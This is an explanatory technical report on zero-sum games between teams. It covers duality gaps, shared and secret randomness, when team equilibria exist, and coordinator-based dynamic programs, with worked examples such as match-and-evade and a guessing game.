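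In a stochastic game, the loss can build up over time. In the full match-and-evade game, the ratio is $3.45/1.49 \approx 2.31$, which is above the one-shot bound of 2 because a failure also costs the team its next turn. Suppose instead that the team scores only after ten successes in a row, and any failure ends the game. Ignoring discounting, the team would score with probability $1/2^{10}$ with a shared coin and $1/4^{10}$ without one, a ratio of 1,024. Adding more rounds increases the ratio without limit, even with only two teammates and two actions each. The one-shot bound still applies if each complete strategy counts as one action, but the number of complete strategies grows extremely fast with the number of rounds. For games with several moves, *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) gives bounds based on the number of possible endings of the game.

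### When both sides are teams

If both sides are teams, each can lose from lacking a shared coin. Schulman and Vazirani define this loss, a team's *defensive gap*, as the difference between the game's value when both sides can randomise jointly and what the team can guarantee when its members randomise independently. The duality gap is the sum of the two teams' defensive gaps. A single player has no teammates to coordinate with, so its defensive gap is zero, and in match-and-evade the team's defensive gap equals the whole duality gap of 1.96.

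For payoffs between $-1$ and $1$, no duality gap can exceed 2. Schulman and Vazirani found that when each team has $k$ members with two actions each, the largest possible gap in a one-shot game is exactly

$$2\,(1 - 2^{1-k}).$$

It is zero for single players, 1 for teams of two and about 1.996 for teams of ten. With $m > 2$ actions per player, the gap is at most $2(1 - m^{1-k})$, and in the worst games it also gets arbitrarily close to 2 as the teams grow.

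In one game that reaches the exact bound for two actions, each player chooses 0 or 1. A unanimous team beats a divided one, and the game is a tie if neither team is unanimous. If both are unanimous, Team A wins when the two teams have chosen the same number, and Team B wins otherwise. With joint randomisation, each team can toss one coin for all its members, and the game is even.

Suppose instead that the members of Team A must commit to independent strategies first. Team B then chooses all 0s or all 1s, whichever is less likely to be Team A's unanimous choice. Team A wins only if all its members choose that number, which has probability at most $1/2^k$, and otherwise Team B wins. With ten members per team, Team B wins at least 99.9 per cent of the time. If Team B committed first, Team A would have the same advantage.

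Team A is at this disadvantage even if only two of its members commit before anyone in Team B. One of the two numbers then has at most a 1/4 chance of being both members' choice. Team B can choose that number unanimously and win at least 3/4 of the time, even if the rest of Team A replies afterwards. This holds however large the teams are.

### Which concept fits which team

The right concept depends on whether teammates can agree on a plan and whether they can share a hidden source of chance.

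| What teammates can do | Concept | Team's total in match-and-evade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agree on a plan nor share a coin | Nash equilibrium | Between 0 and 1.49 |
| Agree on a plan, but toss only separate coins | TME | 1.49 |
| Agree on a plan and share a hidden coin | TMECor, which is also the team Nash equilibrium | 3.45 |

If teammates cannot make any agreements, each can only respond to what the others are doing, and a Nash equilibrium is a point where this process might stop. It is a weak prediction for the team, because play could settle at a score of 0 even though both members want to score.

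Agreeing on probabilities removes the poor Nash equilibria, but teammates who can meet in secret can usually also make their random choices together. In Farina's description, the team writes complete plans for all its members, puts them in envelopes and secretly picks one just before the game. The members don't have to meet to pick it. They can each feed an agreed signal, such as the time on a clock, into the same random number generator and all get the same envelope. The opponent may see the clock too, so the rule that turns the time into a plan has to stay secret.

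The TME is more relevant when such secrets are impossible or unsafe. If the match-and-evade team stores its coin tosses in advance and the opponent steals the list, the opponent can match every choice and the team scores nothing. If the players instead toss separate coins at the moment of use, they still guarantee 1.49, even if the opponent knows the whole plan. In some applications, the players have no way to share a coin. Schulman and Vazirani mention a model of evolution in which a species is a team, its genes are the players, and the variants of different genes occur independently.

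Teammates who can talk privately during play are in a stronger position still and, as Farina explains, effectively become a single player. In match-and-evade, talking gives them no advantage over sharing a coin because they have no private information to report. In the attack-and-defence game, talking would help the team a great deal because the signaller could tell the defender which site is vulnerable without informing the attacker.

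The names of these concepts vary between papers. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium" for what this report calls a TMECor. It treats each team as one forgetful player, whose mixed strategy is a draw from a list of complete plans. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) uses "Nash equilibrium" for the case in which players randomise independently and deviate alone. In match-and-evade, an equilibrium in the first sense is worth 3.45, while those in the second sense include one worth 0, so the two papers' results on how hard it is to compute a Nash equilibrium concern different problems. Farina uses "Team Nash equilibrium" for teams that can communicate privately during play.

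### Games that are not zero-sum

When one side's gain is not necessarily the other's loss, different team Nash equilibria can have different payoffs. Subramanian and colleagues give an example with two teammates and one opponent. One teammate chooses top or bottom, the other chooses left or right, and the opponent chooses I or II. Each cell gives each teammate's payoff, followed by the opponent's.

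| Teammates' choices | Opponent chooses I | Opponent chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Top, right | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |
| Bottom, left | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom, right | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

All four outcomes with positive payoffs are Nash equilibria, because any player who deviates alone gets 0. Only two of them, top-left with I and bottom-left with II, are also team Nash equilibria. The team prefers the first and the opponent prefers the second. In the other two outcomes, the teammates can gain by switching together. When the opponent plays I, they can raise their payoff from 1 to 3 by moving from bottom-right to top-left. When the opponent plays II, they can raise it from 1 to 2 by moving from top-right to bottom-left.

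The game also has a mixed-strategy team Nash equilibrium, which is worse for everyone. One teammate always chooses left, the other chooses top with probability 2/3, and the opponent chooses I with probability 2/5. The team's expected payoff is then 1.2 and the opponent's is 2/3. Because the team's payoff is 3, 2 and 1.2 in different equilibria, the game has no single value for the team.

The most the team can guarantee is also 1.2, with or without a shared coin. This figure is a poor guide to what will happen, because it is calculated as if the opponent would give up its own payoff to hurt the team. In a zero-sum game, the opponent never has to give up payoff to do that.

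The two sides also cannot choose their equilibrium strategies separately. When a zero-sum game has a value, any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Here, if the team plays top-left and the opponent plays II, each side is following a different pure team Nash equilibrium, and everyone gets 0. Each side would therefore like to commit first, since the team can secure 3 by announcing top-left and the opponent can secure 2 by announcing II. In a zero-sum game, a side never gains by revealing its strategy before the other side chooses.

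## When does such an equilibrium exist?

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, whether or not some of its players form teams. A team Nash equilibrium, however, may not exist. Match-and-evade, for example, has none when teammates can randomise only independently. If teammates can randomise jointly, each team counts as a single player choosing from a finite list of complete plans, so Nash's theorem guarantees a team Nash equilibrium in every finite game, zero-sum or not. Joint randomisation makes this difference because it changes the shape of the set of strategies.

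### Why the strategy set has to be convex

A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. One player's mixed actions always form a convex set. For example, a car that flips a coin to choose between going north with probability 30 per cent and going north with probability 70 per cent goes north half the time.

Two cars with separate coins are different. Their choices are independent exactly when

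$$P(\text{both north})\,P(\text{both south}) = P(\text{north, south})\,P(\text{south, north}).$$

"Always both north" and "always both south" each satisfy this equation, since both sides are zero. An equal mixture of the two does not, because the left-hand side is $1/4$ and the right-hand side is zero. The independent distributions form a curved surface inside the set of all joint distributions. Joint randomisation allows every distribution in that set, which is convex because a mixture of joint distributions is also a joint distribution.

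Existence proofs rely on the team's ability to mix its plans because, as one side gradually changes its strategy, the other side's best reply may switch suddenly from one plan to another. At the switching point the two plans are equally good, and so is any mixture of them. If the team can play those mixtures, they form a continuous path between the two plans, and fixed-point theorems such as Kakutani's then guarantee a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Otherwise, the only candidate for an equilibrium may be a mixture that the team cannot play.

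### The Guessing Game

Tang and colleagues give an example that makes the missing mixture easy to see. Each of Team A's two members privately sees an independent state, which is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. Each then publicly announces $-1$ or $1$, truthfully or not. Team A earns 1 if exactly one member lies. The two members of Team B hear both announcements, and each guesses the state of a different member of Team A. For each correct guess, Team B gains 1 and Team A loses 1.

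Team A wants to have exactly one liar without letting Team B know which member it is. Team A's reward for having one liar does not come from Team B, so the payoffs do not sum to zero. But Team B cannot influence that reward, so the game works like a zero-sum one.

Suppose all players randomise independently, and let $r$ and $s$ be the probabilities that the first and second members of Team A lie. Team B can always guess at random and get one guess right on average, so it gets at least 1 in any equilibrium. The announcements earn Team A 1 unless both members lie or neither does, so after paying for Team B's guesses its expected total is at most

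$$-\big[\,rs + (1-r)(1-s)\,\big] \;\le\; 0.$$

Team A also has two pure plans in which exactly one member lies, either the first or the second. Under both plans, all four pairs of announcements are equally likely. For any pair, the states under one plan are the opposite of those under the other, so each guess is right under exactly one plan. Across the two plans, Team A gains 2 and loses 2, so whatever Team B does, at least one plan gives Team A a total of 0 or more. Team A must therefore get at least 0 in any equilibrium.

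The total must then be 0, which requires both $rs$ and $(1-r)(1-s)$ to be zero, so one member always lies and the other never does. Team B's best reply is then to decode both announcements, which leaves Team A with $1 - 2 = -1$. But Team A could get 1 by swapping the roles, because both guesses would then be wrong. So there is no team Nash equilibrium.

With joint randomisation, Team A's members can use a shared coin, hidden from Team B, to decide which of them lies. Team A then always earns the first reward. Team B can work out whether the two states are equal, but learns nothing about either state on its own. Whatever Team B guesses, each guess is right half the time, so it gets one of its two guesses right on average and Team A's expected total is $1 - 1 = 0$. If Team B's members guess by tossing separate fair coins, Team A cannot improve its total either, because it can never earn more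 than 1 from the announcements and the random guesses always reduce its total by 1 on average. These strategies form a team Nash equilibrium in which only Team A needs a shared coin.

### What is left without an equilibrium

Even if no equilibrium exists, each team in a finite zero-sum game still has a strategy with the best possible guarantee. Kartik and colleagues point out that this requires only compactness and continuity. With finitely many stages, observations and actions, a strategy is a finite list of probabilities, and the set of such lists is *compact*, meaning that it is bounded and contains all its limit points. The expected cost varies continuously with these probabilities, and so does the worst-case cost. The worst-case cost therefore reaches a minimum, as any continuous function on a compact set does, whether or not the set is convex.

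In the Guessing Game, suppose the members of Team A have separate coins and lie with average probabilities $1/2 + a$ and $1/2 + b$. Team B's best guesses are then right with probabilities $1/2 + |a|$ and $1/2 + |b|$, and Team A's expected total is

$$\left(\tfrac12 - 2ab\right) - \left(\tfrac12 + |a|\right) - \left(\tfrac12 + |b|\right) \;=\; -\tfrac12 - 2ab - |a| - |b|.$$

Both $|a|$ and $|b|$ are at most $1/2$, so $-2ab$ is at most $|a|$. The best choice is $a = b = 0$, where each member ignores its state and announces a random number. This guarantees $-1/2$. Team B can hold Team A to 0 by guessing at random, so the lower value is $-1/2$ and the upper value is 0.

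These two strategies do not form an equilibrium. If Team B guesses at random, Team A can raise its total from $-1/2$ to 0 by appointing a permanent liar. Team A announces at random only to guard against a Team B that knows its strategy.

Kartik and colleagues note that a team Nash equilibrium exists exactly when the upper and lower values are equal, and that any two strategies that give the teams their best guarantees then form an equilibrium. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (Meshram, 2021) shows that if a zero-sum game already has an equilibrium without outside randomness, then adding randomness unrelated to the state, such as a shared coin, benefits neither team. Against the opponents' equilibrium strategy, no plan does better for a team than the value of the game, so no mixture of plans does either.

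The converse is true for finite zero-sum games. If no equilibrium exists with separate coins, there is a duality gap, so at least one team has a positive defensive gap and would benefit from a shared coin.

### Continuous states and actions

Nash's theorem applies only to games with finitely many actions, so it does not cover a car that can choose any speed. With infinitely many actions, even a game between two individuals may have no equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, there is no equilibrium, because either player can beat the other's strategy with near certainty by naming a large enough number.

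Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove an existence theorem for single-stage zero-sum games between teams that allows very general states, observations and actions. Instead of the members' rules, they work with the *strategic measure*, which is the joint probability distribution of the state, the team's observations and its actions. For a team with joint randomisation it has the form

$$P(\omega, y, u) = \sum_z \eta(z)\,\mu(\omega, y)\prod_k \kappa^k(u^k \mid y^k, z),$$

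with an integral in place of the sum if the coin has a continuous range. Here $\omega$ is the state, and $y^k$ and $u^k$ are member $k$'s observation and action. The information structure fixes $\mu$, and the team chooses each member's rule $\kappa^k$. The shared coin $z$, with distribution $\eta$, is independent of the state, the observations and the other team's coin. Removing $z$ gives the strategic measures for independent randomisation. The expected cost is an average under $P$, so it is linear in each team's strategic measure when the other team's is fixed.

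The theorem guarantees an equilibrium under the following conditions:

- Each team can randomise jointly, which makes its set of strategic measures convex.
- The action sets are compact. Speeds from 0 to 50, including both ends, form a compact set, while the set of all whole numbers does not.
- The cost is bounded and changes continuously with the actions, though it may jump as the state changes.
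- Within each team, the state and the members' observations have a joint density relative to some distribution under which they are all independent.

The last condition holds if there are only finitely many states and observations, or if each member sees the state with separate Gaussian noise. It fails if two teammates see the same continuous signal. Suppose both cars see the same number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and go north if its $n$th binary digit is 0. Neither car randomises, but as $n$ grows, their behaviour approaches that of two cars following a shared fair coin that is independent of the number. Cars that randomise independently cannot produce this limit, so the set of strategic measures for independent randomisation does not contain all its limits and is not compact.

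The density condition rules this out. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that if the set for independent randomisation is compact, so is the set of mixtures that a shared coin allows. Fan's minimax theorem then applies, because both teams' sets are convex and compact and the cost is linear and continuous in each. The density condition applies only within a team, so members of opposing teams may see the same signal.

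A similar argument covers discounted zero-sum games with an infinite horizon and finitely many states, observations and actions. There are infinitely many complete plans, but two plans that agree for a long time give nearly the same total, so the argument still has the continuity it needs. These results assume that players may use everything they remember. If they must act on a summary of the past, an equilibrium may not exist. Very large teams can sometimes reach an equilibrium without a shared coin.

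### What a shared coin cannot do

Anantharam and Borkar (2007), in *Common randomness and distributed control*, studied which joint behaviour becomes possible when agents share a coin. A natural conjecture is that a coin can produce any behaviour in which neither agent's action depends on what the other agent sees. They found a counterexample, which Dhingra and Kulkarni (2024), in *Revisiting Common Randomness, No-signaling and Information Structure in Decentralized Control*, recount. Two agents see independent fair bits, $a$ and $b$, and choose numbers $x$ and $y$ from 0, 1 and 2. Each number should be uniformly random whatever the bits are, but the pair should satisfy these relations:

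| Bits $(a,b)$ | Required relation |
|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $y = x$ |
| $(1,0)$ | $y$ is $x$ with 0 and 1 swapped |
| $(0,1)$ | $y = x+1$, counting 0 as the number after 2 |
| $(0,0)$ | $y = 2-x$ |

A shared coin can only select a pair of deterministic rules, one giving $x$ from $a$ and the other giving $y$ from $b$. Suppose the first agent chooses 0 when $a=0$. By the third relation, the second agent must choose 1 when $b=1$. By the first relation, the first agent must then choose 1 when $a=1$. By the second relation, the second agent must choose 0 when $b=0$, but the fourth relation requires it to choose 2. Starting from 1 or 2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. Every pair of rules breaks at least one relation, so no mixture of pairs satisfies all four. All four can be satisfied if the first agent can tell the second its bit $a$.

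This does not affect whether equilibria exist, since the behaviour that a coin allows still forms a convex set. But a team with another device might be able to guarantee more. *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs* (Anantharam, 2025) gives an example with a three-by-three grid. One agent is told a row and fills it with entries of $1$ and $-1$ whose product is $1$. The other is told a column and fills it with such entries so that their product is $-1$. They earn 1 if they agree on the cell where the row and column cross, and lose 1 otherwise. No completed grid can meet all the requirements, because the product of its nine entries would be $1$ when calculated by rows and $-1$ when calculated by columns. If all nine cells are equally likely, agents with a shared coin therefore earn at most $7/9$ on average. Agents who measure entangled quantum particles can earn 1 every time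 without communicating.

Tang and colleagues note that the 2007 paper also contains a zero-sum game involving a team, similar in spirit to the Guessing Game. The teammates in that game all have the same information, whereas those in the Guessing Game see different states.

### Where a team can get a hidden coin

The simplest method is a secret draw before play, as with Farina's envelopes. In a variant of the Guessing Game, the members of Team A have to learn each other's states from public announcements without revealing them to Team B. Before the game, each member draws a card that reads "lie" or "tell the truth" and shows it to the other. Each can then decode the other's announcement, while Team B hears only random numbers. Tang and colleagues also describe a device that sends every member the same random seed at each stage. With this device, the team doesn't have to store its whole plan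 in advance, but it needs a channel that the opponents cannot read.

Teammates may also share private information that can serve as a shared coin flip. If the cars of a fleet report their positions to each other but not to their rivals, the fleet can use any unpredictable detail in an old report as a common random number, as long as the rivals cannot infer it from what they see.

Sometimes only part of a team can share a coin. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies a game in which three teammates and a single opponent each say heads or tails, and the team wins if all four match. The team can guarantee a winning probability of $1/8$ with separate coins, $1/4$ if two teammates share a coin, and $1/2$ if all three do. If each pair of teammates instead shares a random number between 0 and 1, each player sees two of the three numbers. The team could guarantee $1/4$ by ignoring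 one of the numbers, but it can do slightly better by using all three.

Brice and colleagues prove that the team's best strategy is for each player to say heads if both of its numbers are at least $\alpha$, and tails otherwise. All three say heads if all three numbers are at least $\alpha$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^3$. All three say tails if at least two of the numbers are below $\alpha$, which has probability $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$. The best $\alpha$ makes these probabilities equal, so $\alpha^3 - 3\alpha + 1 = 0$. This gives $\alpha \approx 0.347$, and the team wins with probability about 0.278. If the opponent commits first, the team can win at least half the time by naming the opponent's more likely choice. Sharing in pairs narrows the gap between the upper and lower values but does not close it, so there is still no team Nash equilibrium.

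### Making a coin during play

A team without a shared coin may be able to create one if teammates see each other's actions better than the opponent does. Suppose two teammates play the matching game repeatedly against one opponent, who sees the first teammate's choices but not the second's, and doesn't learn the score until the end. In odd rounds, the teammates toss separate coins and win with probability $1/4$. In even rounds, both repeat the second teammate's previous choice, which the opponent has not seen, and they win with probability $1/2$. The opponent then learns that choice by seeing the first teammate repeat it, so the teammates toss separate coins again in the next round. Their average probability of winning a round is $3/8$, halfway between what they could guarantee with separate coins and with a shared one.

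Olivier Gossner and Tristan Tomala studied this kind of *secret correlation* in 2007, in a model where a team repeatedly plays a zero-sum game against one opponent. The teammates see all past actions exactly, while the opponent sees a noisy version of the team's actions. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) simplifies their proof and extends their result. The team divides play into blocks and applies a hash function to the actions in each block. This compresses a long record that the opponent is only partly uncertain about into a shorter string of bits that is almost independent of everything the opponent saw. The teammates use these bits to coordinate in the next block.

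The supply of bits is limited, so the team has to balance actions that score well now against unpredictable actions that produce secret bits for later. Gossner and Tomala assumed that the team also sees the opponent's noisy signals. Valizadeh and Gohari show that the team can guarantee just as much without seeing them. If the opponent sees every action exactly and the teammates share no other private information, the method produces no secret bits.

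Valizadeh and Gohari also study a long repeated game in which a single player can randomise only by using a source that partly leaks to the opponent. The payoff the player can guarantee depends only on the *conditional entropy* of the source, which is the average number of bits per stage that remain uncertain to someone who has seen the leak. The same result applies to a team that acts as one player and relies entirely on a shared source. If the opponent steals a random half of the team's list of coin tosses, the team can guarantee as much as it could with a secure source of half a bit per stage, even if it doesn't know which tosses the opponent has.

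## How can each team be treated as a single player?

A fleet treated as one player usually forgets what its members have seen and done. The *common information approach* avoids this by replacing the team with a *coordinator*, an imaginary player who knows only what all the cars know and never forget. Because a good action for a car depends on what that car has seen privately, the coordinator picks a rule for each car rather than an action, and the car applies the rule to its own observations.

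### One team at a single stage

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) introduces the idea with a team of two members. Each member sees a common signal and a private signal, then chooses an action. Every signal and action has two possible values. A member's strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of common and private signal, so each member has $2^4 = 16$ strategies and the pair has $16 \times 16 = 256$.

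The coordinator sees only the common signal and chooses a *prescription* for each member, which is a rule that maps the member's private signal to an action. For example, a car that privately sees whether its street is jammed and can either stay or turn has four possible deterministic prescriptions: always stay, always turn, turn only if the street is jammed, and turn only if it is clear. Two such cars have $4 \times 4 = 16$ pairs of prescriptions. The coordinator can find the best pair separately for each of the common signal's two values, so it evaluates $16 + 16 = 32$ pairs instead of $16 \times 16 = 256$ strategies.

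This shortcut excludes no strategies, because choosing one of 16 pairs for each of the two common signals still allows all 256. The expected cost is a sum with one term for each common signal, and the pair chosen for one signal does not affect the other term, so the coordinator can minimise the terms separately. The reduction in computation grows with the number of common signals. With ten, the coordinator needs 160 evaluations instead of about 1.1 trillion.

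### One team over time

In the version with many stages, members put some of their observations and actions into a shared memory and may keep others to themselves. Everyone can read the shared memory, and nothing is ever deleted from it. Nayyar and colleagues call this arrangement *partial history sharing*. It covers teams that share everything after a fixed delay or at regular intervals, teams that share only their actions, and teams that share nothing.

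The coordinator now faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of one decision-maker who cannot see the state. The hidden state consists of the system's state and all the members' private information. The coordinator's actions are prescriptions, and its observations are the new entries in the shared memory. By standard POMDP theory, the coordinator can base its choice on its current belief about the hidden state and find the best prescriptions by working backwards from the last stage.

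The team doesn't need an actual coordinator, because its members agree on the coordinator's strategy before the game and each has all the information that strategy uses during it. Every member can therefore work out the current prescriptions alone and follow its own. The coordinator can also do anything the team can, because any team strategy becomes a set of prescriptions once the common information is known. The team's problem and the coordinator's problem therefore have the same lowest cost.

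An older method improves one member's strategy at a time while the others stay fixed. It cannot show that a belief can replace the common history, because a member whose teammate reacts to the whole history may need all of it to predict the teammate. The coordinator avoids this problem by changing all the members' rules together.

In another older method, a designer chooses complete rules in advance, covering every possible common history. The coordinator needs only the part of each rule that applies to the common history that has occurred. This advantage disappears if the members share nothing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the belief then covers the state and every member's complete history of actions and observations.

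### The common information belief

For zero-sum games, Kartik and colleagues give each team its own coordinator. Common information now means what every player on both teams knows. Each prescription maps a member's private information to a distribution over actions, because members may need to randomise. For example, the car that sees whether its street is jammed gets one probability of turning if the street is jammed and another if it is clear.

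Both coordinators track the *common information belief*, the probability distribution over the state and all private information, given the common information and the prescriptions used so far. The belief depends on the prescriptions because they determine what an action reveals. Suppose a street is jammed with probability 1/2, and everyone sees the car on it turn. If the car's prescription was to turn only when the street is jammed, the street is certainly jammed. If the prescription was always to turn, the probability stays at 1/2. If the prescription was to turn with probability 0.9 on a jammed street and 0.3 on a clear one, the probability of a jam becomes $0.45/(0.45+0.15) = 0.75$.

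The general update follows the same steps. Let $\pi_t(x,p)$ be the current belief, where $x$ is the state and $p = (p^1,p^2)$ lists the two teams' private information. Write $\gamma^1(p^1;a)$ for the probability that Team 1's prescriptions lead to the joint action $a$. This is the product of the members' separate probabilities, because they randomise independently. Define $\gamma^2(p^2;b)$ in the same way for Team 2. The rules of the game then give the probability of each next state $x'$, next private information $p'$ and new common information $z$. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over everything the coordinators cannot see gives

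$$Q(x',p',z) = \sum_{x,p,a,b} \pi_t(x,p)\,\gamma^1(p^1;a)\,\gamma^2(p^2;b)\,\mathbb{P}(x',p',z \mid x,p,a,b).$$

Once $z$ is known, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\pi_{t+1}(x',p') = \frac{Q(x',p',z)}{\sum_{\tilde x,\tilde p} Q(\tilde x,\tilde p,z)}.$$

This update has the form $\pi_{t+1} = F_t(\pi_t,\gamma^1,\gamma^2,z)$. It depends on which prescriptions the coordinators chose, but not on why they chose them, so the belief can serve as the state of a new game between them.

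The update requires that players never lose common information. It also requires that the new common and private information depend only on the previous private information, the latest actions and the new observations.

### The upper and lower dynamic programs

In this new game, each coordinator sees the common information and both coordinators' past prescriptions, so both can calculate the belief. Let $\tilde c_t(\pi,\gamma^1,\gamma^2)$ be the expected cost of the current stage. Starting from zero after the last stage, Kartik and colleagues calculate two value functions backwards:

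$$V^u_t(\pi) = \min_{\gamma^1}\max_{\gamma^2}\Big\{\tilde c_t(\pi,\gamma^1,\gamma^2) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^u_{t+1}(F_t(\pi,\gamma^1,\gamma^2,z))\big]\Big\},$$

$$V^l_t(\pi) = \max_{\gamma^2}\min_{\gamma^1}\Big\{\tilde c_t(\pi,\gamma^1,\gamma^2) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^l_{t+1}(F_t(\pi,\gamma^1,\gamma^2,z))\big]\Big\}.$$

The upper and lower values of the coordinators' game are $V^u_1$ and $V^l_1$ at the initial belief. If the game begins with some common information, they are the averages of $V^u_1$ and $V^l_1$ over the initial beliefs that information can produce.

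These equations resemble Shapley's, with beliefs in place of states and prescriptions in place of mixed actions. If each team has one member and both players always see the state, the equations reduce to the finite-horizon version of Shapley's recursion.

With larger teams, the order of the minimum and the maximum can matter, because a prescription lets the members randomise only separately. They could randomise jointly if the coordinator chose the whole list of prescriptions at random, using a coin hidden from the other team. Kartik and colleagues do not work out that case but expect their approach to extend to it with some modifications.

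### How the coordinators' game bounds the real one

Let $L$ and $U$ be the lower and upper values of the real game, and let $\hat L$ and $\hat U$ be those of the coordinators' game. The central result of Kartik and colleagues is

$$L \;\le\; \hat L \;\le\; \hat U \;\le\; U.$$

If the real game has a team Nash equilibrium, all four values are equal. Whether or not one exists, the inequalities imply that Team 1 cannot guarantee a cost below $\hat U$ and Team 2 cannot guarantee a cost above $\hat L$.

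To see why $\hat U \le U$, suppose Team 1 commits to a strategy that its members could use in the real game. Team 2's coordinator knows this strategy and can work out Team 1's prescriptions from the common information, so seeing them does not help. The strategy therefore has the same worst-case cost in both games. But Team 1's coordinator can also choose strategies that react to Team 2's past prescriptions, and these extra options cannot raise the lowest worst-case cost. The same argument with the teams swapped gives $L \le \hat L$. The middle inequality, $\hat L \le \hat U$, holds because committing first never helps.

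A single period of match-and-evade shows how loose the bounds can be. When the teammates randomize independently, their success probability has a lower value of $L = 1/4$ and an upper value of $U = 1/2$. If all three players choose simultaneously, the coordinators' game has the same two values.

If the teammates choose a moment earlier, without the opponent seeing their choices, the real game doesn't change. In the coordinators' game, however, the opponent's coordinator sees the teammates' probabilities before choosing, so both values are 1/4. If the opponent instead chooses first, without the teammates seeing the choice, both values are 1/2. The coordinators' game can therefore have a value when the real game has none, and that value can depend on an order of moves that makes no difference to the real players.

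### Why a coordinator's strategy may fail in the real game

Even when the values agree, the team may be unable to use a strategy that is optimal for the coordinator. To follow it, the members need the current belief, which depends on the opponents' past prescriptions. The members may have seen the opponents' actions, but they never see the prescriptions that produced them.

Suppose a rival secretly parks in the north or the south street, and then a searcher looks in one of them. The searcher loses 1 point if it looks in the wrong street. Each player can ensure that the searcher's expected loss is 1/2 by choosing between the streets with equal probability, so the real game has a value of 1/2.

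In the coordinators' game, the searcher's coordinator sees the probability $q$ with which the rival parked in the north. If it looks in the more likely street, and in the north when both are equally likely, the expected payment is the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$. This is at most 1/2, so the strategy is optimal.

The real searcher does not see $q$. If it assumes that the rival parked at random and follows the strategy, it looks in the north every time. The rival can then always park in the south, so the searcher always loses 1. The dynamic program gives the correct value, but it does not account for the searcher's need to be unpredictable.

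### Earlier work on individual players

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) used coordinators for games between two individuals, including non-zero-sum games. It avoided the problem of unseen prescriptions by assuming that the belief depends only on the common information, not on the strategies the players have used.

This assumption holds, for example, if the players share all observations and actions after one stage. They then have no private information about past stages, although some facts may remain unknown to all of them. With a two-stage delay, the previous stage's actions are still private, and any estimate of them depends on the strategies used to choose them. The assumption also holds if the players' actions affect neither the state nor the information they receive, because the belief then doesn't need to account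 for those actions.

If beliefs do not depend on prescriptions, the players can find an equilibrium by solving a series of one-stage games backwards in time. In each game, a player knows its own private information and minimises its current cost plus its expected future cost. It can choose the best action for each private observation separately. If beliefs did depend on prescriptions, these choices would be linked. For example, a car that changed what it does on a clear street would also change what others infer when it turns on a jammed one.

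*Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Kartik and Nayyar, 2019) dropped the assumption for zero-sum games between individuals. Its coordinators remember past prescriptions, as in the later work on teams. If both individuals have perfect recall, a Nash equilibrium exists, so the two dynamic programs give the value of the game. An equilibrium is not guaranteed for teams whose members randomise independently, so the programs may give only bounds on the value.

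### When only one team's prescriptions affect the belief

Team 1 can use its coordinator's strategy if Team 2's prescriptions drop out of the update, leaving

$$\pi_{t+1} = F_t(\pi_t,\gamma^1,z).$$

The members of Team 1 know their own prescriptions and see $z$, so they can calculate the correct belief whatever Team 2 is doing. Kartik and colleagues prove that $\hat U = U$ in this case, and that the upper dynamic program gives Team 1 a strategy with the best possible guarantee in the real game.

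They identify several information structures with this property:

- **Team 2 has no secrets.** Its members all have the same information, and every member of Team 1 has it too. Team 1's members may still see different things. The attack-and-defence game is an example.
- **Team 2's secrets last one stage.** Its members make private observations, but these observations and the team's actions become public at the next stage.
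- **Team 2 affects only the costs.** Its actions do not influence the state or anyone's observations, and no player uses its past actions to choose new ones.
- **Team 2's local states have no later effect.** Everyone sees a global state and all past actions, and each player also sees a local state of its own. Team 2's current local states do not influence any later state. The initial distribution must also have a suitable form, such as independence between the teams' local states.
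- **Everyone has the same information.** Neither team's prescriptions affect the belief, so the programs give strategies for both teams.

When Team 2 has no secrets, the property follows from the formula for $Q$. Everyone sees Team 2's action $b$, and its probability $\gamma^2(b)$ does not depend on anything hidden, so the same factor appears in every term of the numerator and denominator and cancels. When Team 2's secrets last one stage, the factor is $\gamma^2(p^2;b)$. It also cancels, because both $p^2$ and $b$ are public by the time the players update the belief.

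Team 2 can still influence the state under this property. In the attack-and-defence game, the attacker's choice determines whether it stays active, but everyone sees that choice.

In the parking game, the property fails for the searcher because the rival's prescription determines the belief about where it parked. The property holds for the rival, which can therefore use the lower program to find its correct strategy of parking in each street with probability 1/2.

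### How each member recovers an action

Before play, Team 1 solves the upper program and gives every member the same table of prescriptions, with an entry for each possible belief. In practice, the table may be a function that a computer evaluates when needed. At each stage, every member does the following:

1. It reads the new common information.
2. It updates the belief using this information and the prescriptions that the table gave for the previous belief.
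3. It looks up the team's prescriptions for the new belief.
4. It applies its own prescription to its private information, which gives a distribution over its actions.
5. It draws an action from this distribution using its own source of chance.

The first stage has no previous prescription, so members start from the initial belief. They then all calculate the same beliefs and prescriptions without talking to each other. If several prescriptions are equally good at some belief, the shared table ensures that everyone uses the same one.

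In the attack-and-defence game, the signaller and the defender both track the probability that the left site is vulnerable. The signaller's prescription contains two distributions over signals, one for each possible vulnerable site. The defender has no private information, so its prescription is a single distribution over the two sites.

The algorithm does not give Team 2 a strategy that guarantees it the best worst-case result. Kartik and colleagues computed the attacker's switch to targeted attacks at a belief of 0.72 as a best reply to Team 1's strategy, so an attacker who used it might do badly against a different signalling rule.

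### What the computation costs

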